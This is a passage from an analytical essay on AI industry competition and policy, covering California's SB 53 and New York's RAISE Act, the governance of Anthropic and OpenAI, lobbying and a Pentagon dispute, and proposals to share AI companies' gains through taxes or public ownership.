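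A month later Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and should stop asking for evaluators to police competitors that weren't at the frontier (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, argues that audits, like other fixed costs, burden start-ups most. It compares AI with aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. It favors making developers pay for the harm they cause instead, since liability grows with a product's effects. That would spare small companies most of the cost, but a start-up that helped cause a billion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

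Amodei called Baker's argument "a false choice" and replied that rules can exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does. He said open-weight models help to distribute AI but aren't enough, because frontier developers and the big hardware suppliers still control most of the computing power (The Tribune).

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York duties below come from the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

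| Duty | Frontier developer with less revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | No | In New York |

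Amodei is right about these two laws. A start-up that trains smaller models has none of these duties, and a start-up with a frontier model but little revenue has only light duties. Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The airlines' regulator used an approval requirement to keep newcomers out.

The thresholds still put companies just above them at a disadvantage. If the extra duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but only about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Under the affiliate rule, a small laboratory owned by a big company also counts as large.

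The fines are similarly uneven. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The state's amendment cut that maximum from $10 million and replaced a threshold based on computing power with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Future rules could be more of a barrier. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may need legislation later, and it requires California officials to recommend each year whether to change its definitions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks a requirement for outside audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

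Amodei also wants governments to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier. That may be sensible for safety, but these are the models that limit what Anthropic can charge. An exemption for small companies does little for competition if it ends just as they become serious rivals. A two-week test would hardly matter, but a six-month one would more than double open-weight models' present lag behind the frontier, which is about four months.

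The point about computing power is correct but doesn't settle the dispute. An open model can't help a company that has no chips to run it on, but it lets any hosting company with chips undercut the developer on price. This moves some power from model developers to cloud companies. Regulating models wouldn't make the supply of chips less concentrated either.

### Who controls the developers

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Some people hope that this kind of legal structure will keep a developer from abusing its power. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so a customer that lost access to Claude could not.

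Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four can control the outcome (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). After the share sale, each founder also owned about 3.2 per cent of the main class of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares give each founder another 1.6 per cent of the votes, so the seven have about 61 per cent when they agree.

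The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Its trustees are supposed to be independent and own no shares in the company. They could in principle replace most of a board that put revenue ahead of safety. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a good governance body rather than a safety body.

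The arrangement is meant to outlast the founders. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has formal control of OpenAI. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. At the time, largely the same people sat on both boards, which makes it hard to see the foundation as an independent check.

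On paper, OpenAI's foundation matters more than Anthropic's status as a benefit corporation, because OpenAI has the same status and its foundation can also choose the company's whole board. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) nevertheless calls Anthropic's status the bigger deal.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power can have little effect. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and they could have taken most of the company's value with them. Within a week Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were gone.

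Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares, and SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its share sale, as the reporter Cory Weinberg describes. Google's founders also hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so their managers have more reason to worry about investors.

Founder control could make a developer either more or less dangerous to its customers. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its financial results (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Four founders could turn down a profitable plan to squeeze application companies, but they could also operate at a loss in the legal market for years, and no outside investor could stop them. Customers have no vote in either case, so access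 to a good rival model protects them better than a good board would.

### Political influence and disputes with governments

AI companies and their backers spend money on both sides of the argument over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour lighter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. That was large for a political donation but only about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

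The lobbying over AI bills in California is better evidence that large companies can weaken rules than that developers seek regulation to keep out rivals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, after the technology industry objected. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 after more lobbying, giving up provisions on safety and liability. OpenAI raised concerns about SB 53, while Anthropic supported it. If the law were a reliable way to protect the two leaders, they would probably have agreed about it.

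Governments also depend on these companies as suppliers. In early 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to end the military's dependence on Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Hegseth used two supply-chain laws against the company. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

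Neither side could force the other to give in. The Pentagon could threaten to leave because other developers sold comparable models, and Anthropic could refuse because most of its revenue came from businesses. If Claude had been the only adequate model, the Pentagon might have had to accept Anthropic's limits. Some people would welcome those limits, but a company with different values could use the same power to demand something else. A government can protect itself by making sure its critical systems work with at least two developers' models.

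The order that took Fable offline showed that officials have leverage too. A developer that needs a government's permission to sell may hesitate to challenge that government, even when the law supports the developer.

### Sharing the gains

Taxes and public ownership would share out some of the gains from market power without reducing it. In 2021 Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. They would pay in shares, which would go to all adult citizens through a national fund.

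At the price of its share sale, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so it would hand over shares worth $27.5 billion in the first year. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, would hand over about $31 billion. Together, the shares would be worth about $220 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. If both companies' values stayed the same and nobody sold, the public would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years.

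A tax on profits would raise much less today. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, so an extra 20 per cent tax on its operating profit would have raised nothing. Even in Goldstein and Salib's hypothetical future, where four developers each make $100 billion of profit, the tax would raise only $80 billion a year. Competition would have passed most of the gains to customers, so the government would have to tax those customers' incomes or spending to collect a larger share.

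The best choice therefore depends on whether one developer keeps a large lead. If so, a public stake could become extremely valuable. If competition lasts, the stake might pay little, but people would gain more from cheap AI.

Narechania and Sitaraman have suggested distributing developers' profits to users. Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier developers are putting all their profits into research, so a payout now would either be zero or slow innovation. Paying in shares avoids taking cash out of the company, but it dilutes the other shareholders and makes new developers less attractive to investors. A tax that began only above a certain value would reduce that effect for start-ups.

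Some of the gains may reach the public through charity. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would be worth about $111 billion at the offer price. The founders will choose which causes receive the money, whereas an elected government would decide how to spend tax revenue.

Public ownership could also weaken competition. A government that owned a fifth of Anthropic and OpenAI would lose money whenever a new rival forced them to cut their prices, much as Google now loses a little when Anthropic does badly. The government would also be responsible for regulating both companies. Giving the fund non-voting shares would keep politicians from running the companies, but wouldn't remove the government's interest in high prices. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would have less of this problem, because the banks, law firms and manufacturers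 it owned shares in would gain from cheaper AI.
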